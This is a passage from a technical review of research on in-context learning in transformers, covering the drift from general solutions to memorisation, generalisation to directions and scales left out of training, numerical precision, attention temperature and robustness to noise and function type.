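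The same model explains why copying may later fade. Once copying works, very little error remains, so memorisation slows sharply but continues. If training also penalises large weights in the attention layer, copying shrinks as recall makes it redundant. Without that penalty, the simplified model keeps copying forever. Experiments by Singh and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Copying still declined when they penalised only the attention layers, and it declined less when they penalised the feed-forward or image-processing layers. But it also declined with no penalty at all, so this mechanism cannot be the only one. In regression, a model can in principle shift to memorising without any penalty, because memorising lowers the loss.

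### Where the accounts disagree

The complexity and learning-speed accounts overlap. Gradient descent may well find simpler algorithms sooner, in which case both accounts would describe the same process. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the speed of learning but not the task list or the available solutions. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the general solution in this way, its threshold rose, and the posterior formula could fit the rise only with refitted parameters.

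The two accounts also differ on the role of chance. The learning-speed account predicts that runs near the threshold split into two groups, because the time copying takes to develop depends exponentially on the starting weights. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed this in about 250 runs at 9,666 items, where copying appeared either fairly early or not at all. The posterior formula cannot produce this split, because it gives every run with the same settings the same weight $p$. Its smooth mixtures seem to fit regression better, where the models of Carroll and colleagues with 182 and 256 tasks settled between the two predictors.

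The evidence on the effect of width conflicts. When Park and colleagues made the embedding (the vector that represents each token) four times wider, the general algorithm needed 16 times as many training chains to appear. Singh and colleagues also widened the embedding, but learning from the context peaked higher and declined more slowly. They attribute this to less competition for space inside the network. The tasks differ, and memorising lowers the loss little or not at all in Singh and colleagues' image task, which may be why the extra space did not favour memorising. No experiment has tested that explanation directly.

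The largest open question is whether every model with a finite task list would eventually memorise it. In the posterior formula, $t^*$ is finite whenever memorising lowers the loss, however slightly, although it can become too long to observe. The upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues estimated for Markov chains would instead set a hard limit on memorisation. In their experiments, the time between the appearance of the general solution and its loss grew roughly as

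$$(7{,}000 - M)^{-2},$$

where $M$ is the number of training chains. By this law the general solution lasts about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Carroll and colleagues examined why the drift stops on long lists and reached no firm conclusion.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* found that, in regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer moved closer to both ridge and the memorising predictor, but faster towards the memorising one. A shrinking distance from ridge therefore doesn't rule out a drift towards memorisation, which matters for the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to ridge. But these runs used far fewer tasks than the 32,768 in that claim and lasted only 100,000 updates, so they don't show that the transformer always ends up memorising.

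### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers often stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise. This fails if the held-out data come from the training tasks, because a model that is memorising those tasks keeps improving on new data from them. The validation set therefore has to contain new tasks. A developer can then keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation error and report its error on a separate set of new tasks, since choosing the best of many checkpoints makes the validation error too low.

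Regularisation is an alternative to early stopping. In the image experiments, a moderate penalty on all the weights prevented the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the model, but the model then recalled few or no labels. The decline returned when the penalty was too strong.

Papers should also report test results with the length of training, the number of tasks, the learning-rate schedule and any weight penalty. Near a threshold, they should report results for several random seeds separately, because if half the runs generalise and half memorise, the average error describes neither group. A curve of error on new tasks over the whole of training would be even better, since a single good score cannot show whether the model is still improving or has started to get worse.

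These experiments all use models that see the same tasks repeatedly. They do not test whether a model that always receives new tasks, such as the Gaussian mixture transformer of Chen and colleagues, would become more closely tied to its training range with longer training.

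## Does the model solve tasks in directions that training left out?

The experiments with finite task lists drew their test vectors from the same distribution as the list, so training did not systematically leave out any direction. Two studies from 2025 did leave directions out, and their headline claims contradict each other. Goddard and colleagues report that a transformer trained on part of the task space can generalise to all of it. Hill and colleagues report that transformers fail outside the part they were trained on, and conclude that transformers do not learn least squares.

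| | Goddard and colleagues | Hill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 10 | 20 |
| Examples per context | 50 | 40 |
| Restriction in training | Regression vectors lie within a fixed angle of one direction | Inputs or regression vectors lie in a 10-dimensional subspace |
| Test | Vectors from the rest of the sphere | Inputs or vectors from the other 10 dimensions |
| Result | Low error everywhere if the angle is wide enough | High error |

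The results are compatible because the studies excluded different kinds of vectors from training. Goddard and colleagues trained on vectors that span the whole space, so every excluded vector is a weighted sum of vectors allowed in training. Hill and colleagues confined training to half the dimensions, and no weighted sum of vectors from that half has a component in the other half.

### Training on part of a sphere

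Goddard and colleagues gave every regression vector length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. They chose one point as the pole and drew the training vectors uniformly from a cap, meaning all points within a given angle of the pole. A 90-degree cap covers half the sphere and a 180-degree cap covers all of it. They trained a 10-layer transformer on each of 12 caps, from 15 to 180 degrees, with a new vector for every context. They then measured each model's error on vectors from 5-degree bands at distances up to the opposite pole.

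Without label noise, models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside their cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps had low and nearly equal error in every band. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135 degrees.

In 10 dimensions, a 120-degree cap covers 94% of the sphere's surface, so the remaining region these models generalised to was small. But the share of the surface covered does not seem to set the threshold, because in 3 dimensions the same cap covers only 75% and the transition still came at about 120 degrees. By contrast, the number of training tasks that Raventós and colleagues found necessary grew with the dimension.

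Depth made no difference either, as models with 2, 3 and 10 layers changed their behaviour at about the same angle. The angle did vary with the type of problem. It was about 135 degrees in a classification task, and about 60 or 135 degrees for a small nonlinear network, depending on how the experimenters drew the network's parameters. The 120-degree figure is therefore specific to noise-free linear regression.

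Goddard and colleagues also varied the length of the test vectors while keeping their directions within the training cap. Models trained on caps of at least 45 degrees remained accurate on vectors shorter than 1, although every training vector had length 1.

To test how cap width interacts with the number of training tasks, they trained 480 models, four for each combination of 12 cap widths and 10 list lengths from 4 to 2,048 vectors. They divided each loss by its largest possible value and counted a result below 0.01 as good generalisation. Near the opposite pole, this cut-off corresponds to a squared error of 0.04, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

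Models trained on short lists failed on new vectors even inside the cap. Models trained on long lists solved new tasks inside the cap, but solved tasks near the opposite pole only when the cap was also wide. The cap angle needed there depended on the list length, so neither had a single threshold for generalisation.

### Why the Bayes estimator for the cap would fail

On an excluded task, a Bayes estimator confined to the training cap can at best return the nearest allowed vector. Suppose the true vector lies 175 degrees from the pole and the cap ends at 120 degrees. The nearest allowed vector is then 55 degrees away, and its squared error is

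$$2 - 2\cos 55^\circ \approx 0.85.$$

The transformers above the threshold had errors far below this, which is good evidence that training produced a broader rule than the loss required.

The same comparison is much less informative for narrow caps, where even a model that always predicted zero would beat the Bayes estimator. Goddard and colleagues describe generalisation as nontrivial from about 45 degrees, where their transformers already did better than the Bayes estimator. At that width, the nearest vector in the cap is 130 degrees from the test vector and has a squared error of 3.3. The Bayes estimator is harder to beat than a zero prediction only for caps wider than about 115 degrees.

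Above the threshold, the transformers' errors resembled those of least squares, except that they did not fall to exactly zero after 10 examples. A Bayes estimator with a prior covering the whole sphere would also fit this description. Goddard and colleagues do not identify which prior, if any, would reproduce the models' behaviour outside the cap.

### Training on half the dimensions

Hill and colleagues randomly split a 20-dimensional space into two perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces. In one version of the experiment, all training inputs lie in the first subspace, while the regression vectors range over all 20 dimensions. In the other, the regression vectors lie in the first subspace, while the inputs range over all 20 dimensions. The transformer has 12 layers and trains for 500,000 updates on noise-free data.

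In both versions, the model did well in the training subspace and badly in the other, although least squares works equally well in both. The models also failed outside the training subspace when Hill and colleagues split the dimensions unevenly, confining the regression vectors to 5 dimensions or to 15, which is three quarters of the total.

They then blended familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Write $P_A x$ for the part of an input in the training subspace and $P_B x$ for the part in the other subspace. The test inputs were

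$$x_t = t\,P_A x + (1-t)\,P_B x,$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1. The error rose gradually as $t$ fell from 1. Blending also shortens the inputs, to about 71% of their usual length at the midpoint. Least squares is indifferent to input length, but a transformer may not be, so the curve combines a change of direction with a change of scale.

Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer produces such a curve by running least squares on only the part of each input that lies in the training subspace. They compared the transformer with a baseline that does this, projecting every input onto the subspace but keeping the original labels, which still depend on the discarded part. The transformer's errors differed from the baseline's, so the transformer was not simply using this method.

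### Did training provide any signal about the missing directions?

Goddard and colleagues argue that we should expect this failure, because a task vector in the excluded subspace is orthogonal to every training vector. A more general version of this argument is that training gave the model no information about the missing directions, so no learner could have inferred how to handle them.

The reply is convincing when the training inputs have no component in the second subspace. The weights that process that component can then take any value without changing the training loss, so training does not push them towards the values that least squares would need.

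Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a formal condition in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*. They study a linear transformer that learns to solve systems of linear equations from examples. They call a training distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if, in the limit of large samples, every setting of the weights that is optimal for training is also optimal for the test. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the transformer to generalise when the task distribution changes.

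A small case shows how the condition can fail. Suppose each task is a matrix $B$ that the model has to apply to new inputs, and the trained model effectively applies $PBQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are weight matrices. If every training task is a multiple of the identity matrix, every pair with $Q = P^{-1}$ has zero training error. Most of these pairs still fail on new tasks, because $PBP^{-1}$ differs from $B$ for most other matrices $B$.

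The reply is less convincing when the regression vectors are confined to a subspace, because training then does give information about the missing directions. The inputs have components in those directions, but the training labels never depend on them. The best rule for the training tasks therefore ignores these components, which lets the model work out a task from about 10 examples instead of 20. Hill and colleagues found that the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the training subspace, as expected if the model had learned this shortcut.

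A Bayes estimator whose prior covers only the training subspace would fail the same test, so this failure is compatible with the broad-prior hypothesis. The failure on unfamiliar inputs is incompatible with it, because a Bayes estimator takes the inputs as given and makes no assumption about their distribution.

The models failed in the omitted directions because they had no training signal there. Least squares needs no such signal, so the failure still counts against the claim that the models run least squares. The experiments do not rule out the weaker claim that a transformer trained in every direction may learn a rule that is accurate in all of them.

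### How much does the precision gap depend on noise-free data?

Hill and colleagues base their conclusion partly on their transformer being less precise than least squares inside the training distribution. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, where their transformers' mean squared error stopped improving at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude above that of simple algorithms such as gradient descent.

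These ratios are so large because the data contain no noise. Next to the practically exact answer of least squares, even a tiny approximation error looks enormous. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of least squares on a new input, over and above the noise in the new label, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 D}{n - D - 1}$$

for $D$ unknowns and $n$ examples with normally distributed inputs. For 20 unknowns, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, this comes to 0.26. An additional approximation error of $10^{-5}$ would be invisible.

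The ridge baseline of Hill and colleagues also had an error orders of magnitude above that of least squares, because its penalty pulls the estimate towards zero even when the data have no noise. The transformer's gap from least squares therefore rules out exact least squares, but not ridge regression or another statistically sound estimator.

Part of the problem may be imprecise arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that transformers struggle to learn to multiply even two numbers precisely. A network could follow the right procedure and still accumulate small errors at each step.

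Hill and colleagues also trained a transformer in all 20 dimensions with noisy labels and tested it without noise. It performed about as well as ridge regression, and worse than both least squares and the transformer trained without noise. They take this as further evidence that the learned rule depends on the training distribution. The rule does depend on it, but the result is a sign of successful adaptation, because ridge regression with a suitable penalty is the Bayes estimator for those noisy training tasks.

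Noise does not explain the failure in directions that training left out. Another model, trained with noisy labels on inputs from the first subspace, still struggled in the second. The potential error there is also much larger, since always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 10 on noise-free tasks in the second subspace. A model that is precise enough for any noisy application in the directions it was trained on can still be useless in the others.

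### The spectral signature

To see how the network itself responds to unfamiliar inputs, Hill and colleagues examined its residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries for each token from layer to layer. They took the vectors just before the final output step and stacked those from one context into a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the matrix's rows are largest, starting with the largest.

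For contexts from the training distribution, two directions dominated and were almost the same across contexts. Hill and colleagues call this stable pair a spectral signature. For contexts with inputs from the missing subspace, the values were spread over more directions, and the leading directions varied.

The signature detects unfamiliar data well. The researchers measured how closely the two leading directions of each context matched a fixed reference pair, and drew a region intended to contain 95% of the familiar contexts. About 94% of new contexts of the familiar kind fell inside it, compared with 19% of those from the missing subspace. For a transformer trained on inputs from all 20 dimensions, the corresponding figures were 91% and 93%. The detector therefore responds to what the model was trained on, not to a peculiarity of the second subspace.

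The restricted model's predictions also depend mostly on these two directions, which account for 98.5% of the size of its final vectors. When Hill and colleagues removed everything else from those vectors, the predictions changed by a mean squared difference of 0.195, about 2% of the variance of the labels. This concentration is less surprising given that the last layer has to produce only one number for each prediction.

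It is less clear whether the signature can predict the size of an error. Hill and colleagues report a correlation of −0.56 between the signature's strength and the loss, but they pooled contexts from both subspaces. Familiar contexts have a strong signature and a low loss, while unfamiliar ones tend to have a weak signature and a high loss, so the difference between the groups could produce the whole correlation. Measuring the correlation within each group would be a stronger test. The signature also does not show which estimation rule the model uses, since ridge regression and a memorised prior could both leave a stable pattern in familiar contexts.

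In a preliminary check, the language model Qwen3-4B had 43% accuracy on a common letter-shift cipher and 10% on a rarer one. The leading directions were again more stable for the common cipher.

### When a model can fill the gaps in its training

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, offer a theory that separates the gaps a model can fill from those it cannot. They analyse a single layer of linear attention with the best possible weights for its training tasks. With long contexts, its prediction for an input $x$ approaches

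$$\hat y = x^\top P\, w,$$

where $w$ is the true regression vector and $P$ projects it onto the span of the training vectors. The model loses the part of $w$ outside the span, as the linear-attention model of Lu and colleagues did with short task lists.

In three dimensions, suppose some training vectors lie along the first axis and the rest along the second. No training vector has two nonzero entries, but the model still solves the task $w = (3, 4, 0)$, because it is the sum of $(3, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 4, 0)$. For $w = (3, 4, 12)$, the model behaves as if the vector were $(3, 4, 0)$. The squared error is $12^2 = 144$, compared with 169 for a prediction of zero.

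The theorem covers training tasks from a union of subspaces, where each training vector lies in one of several perpendicular subspaces. The model then solves tasks anywhere in their combined span, including regions where the training distribution has zero probability. Linear attention applies the same matrix to every task, so a model that is exact for two vectors must also be exact for their sum. It cannot represent the empty region between the subspaces, so it cannot specialise by excluding that region.

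The guarantee requires long contexts. For two five-dimensional subspaces without noise, the bound ensures an error below 0.1 only when the context contains more than 539 examples, while least squares needs only as many examples as there are unknowns.

Outside the span, more examples do not help. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, show that if the test subspace is tilted away from a $q$-dimensional training span by an angle $\theta$, the error tends to

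$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2.$$

With $q = 10$ and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees. The 90-degree case matches an experiment by Hill and colleagues, who confined the regression vectors to 10 of 20 dimensions in training and tested on the other 10. According to the theory, the model should do no better in this case than one that always predicts zero.

Experiments with GPT-2-style transformers agreed with both parts of the theory. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer model in 20 dimensions on vectors from two five-dimensional subspaces. With enough examples, its error was close to zero on tasks between the two subspaces, while its error on tasks outside their span settled at the value the formula gives. This agreement is informative because a full transformer, unlike linear attention, could have learned to treat the two subspaces separately. Kwon and colleagues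 call this a fundamental limit of in-context learning, but results from two architectures are not enough to support that claim.

The theory keeps the distribution of the inputs fixed, so it does not cover the version of Hill and colleagues' experiment with confined inputs. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses changed inputs for one layer of softmax attention. Each input is one of $K$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the model has to find the examples in the context whose input matches the new one, then copy their label. If the test inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs, every comparison gives a score of zero. The model then averages the labels of all $K$ inputs equally, and its squared error is $1 - 1/K$, only $1/K$ below the error from always predicting zero.

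For inputs, however, lying within the training span does not guarantee that the model succeeds. In Deng and colleagues' model, the trained attention layer compares inputs after removing the direction of their average. A test input that points exactly in that direction lies within the span but has a score of zero with every example, so the model again averages all labels equally. This model looks up matching inputs rather than fitting a regression to varied ones, so the result shows only that the span rule for tasks does not automatically extend to inputs.

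### Alignment between training and test tasks

A training distribution can cover every direction and still cover some of them thinly. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* replaces the yes-or-no condition about spans with a measure of degree. It derives an exact formula for the error of linear attention in high dimensions when the training and test vectors have different covariance matrices, which describe how strongly the vectors vary in each direction. One part of the error measures misalignment:

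$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{D}\operatorname{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\, K\right).$$

Here $C_{\text{test}}$ is the covariance matrix of the test vectors, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix $K$ sets a penalty for each direction, which is high where the training vectors vary little. If the training and test vectors vary along the same axes, the formula multiplies the test variance on each axis by that axis's penalty and averages the results.

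As a simplified example in two dimensions, let the penalty on each axis be $1/(c + 0.2)$, where $c$ is the training variance on that axis and 0.2 stands for the blurring caused by short contexts and noise. Training variances of 1.8 and 0.2 then give penalties of 0.5 and 2.5. Equal variances of 1 give a penalty of 0.83 on both axes.

| Test variances | Misalignment after training on (1.8, 0.2) | Misalignment after training on (1, 1) |
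|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| (1, 1) | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| (0.2, 1.8) | 2.30 | 0.83 |

The model trained unevenly does best when the test tasks concentrate on its stronger axis even more than the training tasks did. It does worst when the test tasks favour the neglected axis. Training evenly protects against this but results in a higher penalty on tasks that favour the stronger axis. The full error has a second term that depends on the training distribution, so the comparison between columns is only illustrative. Within a column, total test variance is the same, so the ranking of test distributions under the full formula depends only on misalignment.

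The actual penalties also depend on the number of training tasks, the context length and the noise, because these determine how well the model can learn the training covariance. In a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across test distributions, compared with 0.39 for a general-purpose measure of matrix similarity. However, these test distributions all varied along the same axes as the training distribution, so the experiment did not include rotated subspaces like those of Kwon and colleagues.

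The formula also shows that a mismatch between the training and test distributions can sometimes help. If there are few training tasks per dimension, the error can be lower when the training vectors are more concentrated on the leading directions than the test vectors are, because the model learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. The benefit weakens as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration leaves the model unable to handle the rest of the test distribution. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* also finds that adding training tasks can lower or raise the test error, depending on how well the two distributions align. It is therefore safe to recommend more diversity only when the developer knows which tasks the model will face.

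### What the linear theories do not explain

These results account well for the failure with confined regression vectors, but not for the threshold that Goddard and colleagues found. Any cap, however narrow, spans the whole space, so by the span rule a model trained on a 15-degree cap should solve tasks everywhere on the sphere, given long enough contexts.

Uneven coverage does not explain the threshold either. A 90-degree cap is half the sphere, and by symmetry its vectors have the same mean square in every direction as vectors from the whole sphere. A linear-attention model trained on tasks from that cap would therefore have the same ideal weights as one trained on all directions. Yet the transformers trained on the cap did worse on tasks from the other half.

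The discrepancy is especially clear at the opposite pole. Reversing a regression vector reverses the sign of every noise-free label and changes nothing else. Least squares, ridge regression and linear attention then reverse the sign of their predictions, so each is exactly as accurate at one pole as at the other. The transformers trained on narrow caps did much worse at the opposite pole, so they had not learned a rule with this property. They had probably learned to rely on training vectors always pointing towards one side.

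This may also explain why the GPT-2-style model of Kwon and colleagues solved tasks in directions between its training subspaces. Its training vectors came from normal distributions centred on zero, so each vector and its reverse were equally likely. Training on a narrow cap and its mirror image around the opposite pole would test this explanation. If training on only one side caused the failure in the cap experiments, a model trained on both caps should do well at both poles, and any remaining errors should be largest midway between them.

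## Does it survive changes in scale, inputs, noise or type of function?

Besides leaving out directions, researchers can make test tasks unfamiliar by using larger numbers, different inputs, another kind of noise or another type of function. Some of these changes leave the old estimator correct. For example, least squares stays exact on noise-free linear data however large the regression weights are. Others require a different estimator. No linear rule fits a quadratic function, so even a perfect implementation of least squares would fail on one.

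| Change at test time | Least squares | Bayes estimator for the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger regression vectors, no noise | Still exact | Still exact if its prior covers them |
| Different inputs | Still correct if the inputs determine the vector | Still correct, unless training tied certain inputs to certain tasks |
| More noise | Right on average, but ridge with a larger penalty is more accurate | Penalty too small, which matters mainly in short contexts |
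| Noise with extreme outliers | Unreliable | Relies on the wrong noise model |
| Another type of function | Best fit of the wrong type | Best fit among the training functions |

Changes of scale and inputs therefore give the clearest tests of whether a transformer has learned a general procedure.

### Scale and numerical precision

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* uses noise-free problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. A 12-layer transformer receives the input matrix and the targets, and has to return the unknowns. In training, the unknowns came from a standard normal distribution. The singular values of every matrix, which set the speed of gradient descent, ranged from 1 to 5 in both training and testing.

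Multiplying the targets by ten raised the transformer's mean squared error by a factor of $10^8$. Because the error is squared, the change in scale accounts for a factor of 100. The remaining factor of a million is a loss of accuracy relative to the size of the targets. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept the same order of precision.

Adding layers did not close the gap, even on familiar problems. Transformers with 32 and 64 layers had almost the same error, about $10^{-8}$, which is nearly a million times that of gradient descent. Part of the cause is again imprecise multiplication. A gradient step for the problem $Ax = b$ requires the product $A^\top(Ax - b)$, but an 8-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers got its error no lower than $10^{-6}$. A single softmax attention layer with one head also provably cannot square its inputs exactly.

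Their alternative, BaseConv, uses only additions and multiplications. It can represent a gradient step exactly, but BaseConv models trained to solve the whole problem were as imprecise as transformers. A three-layer BaseConv model did much better on the easier task of taking a current guess $x$ and outputting the gradient at that point. With a training method designed to reduce random variation between batches, its error on this task fell to $10^{-13}$. When the experimenters applied this model repeatedly in an ordinary gradient descent loop, the final error was 100,000 times lower than that of their best transformer, and the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar targets was 10,000 times smaller.

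In this experiment, people chose the algorithm and wrote the loop, and the network learned one step. The result shows that a network can learn a step that works well beyond its training data, but it doesn't show that meta-training would discover gradient descent. A three-layer linear-attention model can represent the right rule, and it too learned the step to high precision in training, but it did almost as badly as the transformer on unfamiliar targets, and its repeated steps eventually diverged. Small errors in a polynomial's coefficients may be harmless for small inputs but cause large errors for big ones.

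### The collapse does not need larger numbers

When Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on straight lines, its error rose abruptly once the coefficients left the training range. To check whether this kind of failure required large inputs, they trained another model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Its predictions still degraded sharply, even though the training and test inputs had the same range of magnitudes. Least squares would have stayed exact, because any two distinct points determine a line.

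They found a similar weakness in a problem with 10 inputs, where each task is a random network with one hidden layer. They measured error relative to the size of the targets, so that always predicting zero scores 1. The transformer scored 0.23 on familiar tasks, 0.79 when the targets were ten times as large, and 0.77 when the inputs were three times as large. Tripling the inputs of these networks exactly triples their outputs, so dividing both the inputs and labels by three would turn each problem with tripled inputs back into a training problem. The transformer's higher error on these problems therefore can't be because they are harder.

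This suggests rescaling the data before they enter the transformer. Naim and colleagues tried this on straight lines. They divided the labels in each context by the labels' scale, then multiplied the prediction by the same scale. Predictions improved for coefficients far outside the training range, but the error inside the range rose from 0.000009 to 0.10.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Naim and colleagues propose two architectural causes. One is the final normalisation, which rescales a transformer's last internal vector before the output step. This limits the vector's length and therefore the size of any prediction. A straight line with a nonzero slope can take arbitrarily large values, so a transformer with this design cannot be accurate on all possible inputs. When the researchers moved the new input further out, the predictions settled at fixed values.

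The other proposed cause is attention. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so when a large input pulls them apart, a few tokens receive nearly all the weight. If $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, the effective number of tokens is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The effective number of tokens receiving weight equals the total number of tokens when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single token has all the weight. In the first layer, it fell to about 1.8 when new inputs ranged up to nine times as far as in training.

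Naim and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified attention layer, the output for a very large input $x$ approaches $xa + b$, where $a$ depends on the trained weights and the number of tokens but not on the tokens' values. For a straight line, the prediction should grow with $x$ at a rate given by the slope, which can only be inferred from the values in the context. Since $a$ doesn't depend on those values, the dominant term $xa$ can't adapt to the slope.

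Both effects are real, but the paper's own ablations suggest neither is necessary for the collapse. The table gives mean squared errors for models trained on coefficients between −1 and 1. The bottom row follows directly from the coefficient ranges.

| Model | Training range | Twice the range | Ten times the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 27 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.03 | 36 |
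| Linear attention instead of softmax | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 30 |
| No attention, no final normalisation | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 42 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.4 | 1.8 | 44 |

The model without attention averages its encodings of the context pairs and passes the average to a feed-forward network. It has neither of the two proposed bottlenecks, but it collapsed more severely than the standard transformer. The attention measurements also come from a different test than the results in the table. They were taken with the new input moved and the context kept as it was in training, while the table shows results for changed coefficients and unchanged inputs.

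A model trained on a wider range is further evidence against the output limit as an explanation. Its training inputs and coefficients lay between −5 and 5, so labels could reach 30. Naim and colleagues then tested it on coefficients up to 10 and inputs up to 1, where no label could exceed 20. Its error still rose from 0.03 at the edge of the training range to 1.6. The model could produce outputs of the required size, but its training had not included coefficients that large.

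The training range therefore explains more of the collapse than these parts of the architecture do. But the models do extrapolate a little. At twice the original range, the standard transformer has an error of 0.04, while clipping exact estimates to the training range would give 0.22. For the model trained between −5 and 5, the corresponding errors are 1.6 and 5.6.

The only design in the table that stayed accurate has the estimator built in. Its transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features, and a ridge regression formula then fits the labels using those features, so multiplying the labels by ten necessarily multiplies every prediction by ten. Its error was about 0.2% of the size of the targets, both in the training range and at ten times that range. As with the gradient descent loop, the robustness comes from a rule that the designers supplied.

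### Adjusting the attention temperature

A remedy that takes less compute keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the attention temperature $\tau$, which divides the scores before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly over the tokens. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) derive the best temperature for one layer of approximate softmax attention on linear regression. They set the layer's weights by formula so that it imitates ridge regression, rather than training them.

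Suppose the inputs and regression vectors have variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions in training, and variances $a$ and $b$ at test time. With test noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $l$ tokens, the best temperature is approximately

$$\tau_{\text{opt}} \approx a + \frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b} + a d\right).$$

In long contexts, the optimal temperature approaches the input variance $a$. The layer estimates the regression vector $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$. That average tends to $a w$, and setting the temperature to $a$ corrects it by dividing by $a$. In simulations, adjusting the temperature after a change in input covariance brought the layer back close to the Bayes estimator.

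A single temperature cannot fully correct a change in input variance that differs by direction. For example, suppose the test inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, with a long context, no noise and regression vectors of variance 1. Without adjustment, the layer estimates one coefficient at four times its true value and has an expected squared error of 36, compared with 5 from predicting zero. The best single temperature is about 3.8 and lowers the error to 0.55. A layer with weights set for the new inputs would have an error near zero.

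Some of the reported gain in short contexts may be unrelated to a shift. With $a = b = 1$, little noise and a context as long as the dimension, the formula gives a temperature of about 2, although nothing has changed since training. The constructed weights are not the best for so short a context, and the temperature partly corrects them. Demir and Doğan note that their weights are not always optimal.

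Naim and colleagues found that flattening attention, either after training or throughout, did not help their straight-line models. This result is consistent with the formula, because they enlarged the coefficients and not the inputs. In long contexts $b$ drops out of the formula, so larger coefficients require no change in temperature.

Demir and Doğan also tested the language model Llama2-7B on science questions, using prompts in which some of the example answers were wrong. A suitable temperature improved accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, as the formula predicts for noise.

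### Unfamiliar noise and dependent data

A ridge penalty learned on less noisy data does less harm as the context grows. Take a single slope with prior variance 1 and observations at $x = 1$. Suppose a model has learned the penalty for noise variance 0.25, but the test data have noise variance 4. With four observations, its expected squared error on the slope is 0.89, while the right penalty gives 0.50. With 64 observations, the errors are 0.062 and 0.059. Demir and Doğan's analysis shows the same pattern for their attention layer, where longer contexts reduce the effects of changed noise and changed regression vectors but not of changed input covariance.

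Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable experiments on noise in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*. They trained 12-layer transformers on linear regression with non-normal coefficients, inputs or noise. They compared the transformers with least squares, ridge regression and least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of absolute errors and is less sensitive to outliers. The transformers matched or beat these baselines in nearly every setting.

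"Shift" has a different meaning in this study. Cao and colleagues state that they trained and tested each model on the same distribution in the experiments on inputs. In the coefficient and noise experiments, they also vary the distribution from model to model, but do not say that they tested any trained model on a distribution it had not seen. The results therefore show that meta-training can produce good estimators for many kinds of data, but not that one trained estimator still works when the distribution changes. They do not contradict the failures that Naim and colleagues or Hill and colleagues found.

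The coefficient results fit this reading. When the coefficients came from an exponential distribution, and so were all positive, the transformer beat the baselines in contexts of up to about 30 examples. A model trained on such tasks can learn that coefficients are never negative, which the baselines do not use. When the coefficient vectors were spread evenly over a sphere, which favours no direction, the transformer had no advantage.

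In the tests with dependent data, each input was a fraction $\rho$ of the previous input plus fresh noise, with $\rho$ between 0.2 and 0.8. The transformers closely matched least squares at every $\rho$ tested. This is the right behaviour because least squares remains correct under this kind of dependence. However, the models had trained on dependent inputs.

Some of the noise comparisons favour the transformer. Exponential noise with rate 1 has a mean of 1, so it raises labels by 1 on average. A transformer trained on such data can learn to add 1, but the baselines cannot because they have no intercept. Exponential noise is also never negative, so the maximum-likelihood method must rule out negative residuals. Cao and colleagues treat least absolute deviations as that method, but it allows negative residuals.

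The clearest result is for Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance and is symmetric around zero, so a missing intercept doesn't matter. The transformer improved with more examples, while least squares and ridge did not. With three degrees of freedom, where the variance is finite, the transformer only matched these baselines. Cao and colleagues did not include an estimator designed for Student-t noise, so it is unclear how close the transformer came to the best achievable error. They also say in one place that the models in the noise experiments were trained with absolute error and in another that they were trained with squared error. This inconsistency weakens their claim that the models adapted to the noise despite a squared-error objective.

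### Another type of function

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained each transformer on one type of function with 20 inputs (linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks), then tested it on all three. As a benchmark for each transformer, they used gradient descent to fit a function of the type it was trained on to the test context.

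On an unfamiliar type of function, the transformer's error approached the benchmark's as the context grew. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic data as a linear model fitted to that data. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning finds a near-optimal solution among the functions seen in training and does not learn a new type.

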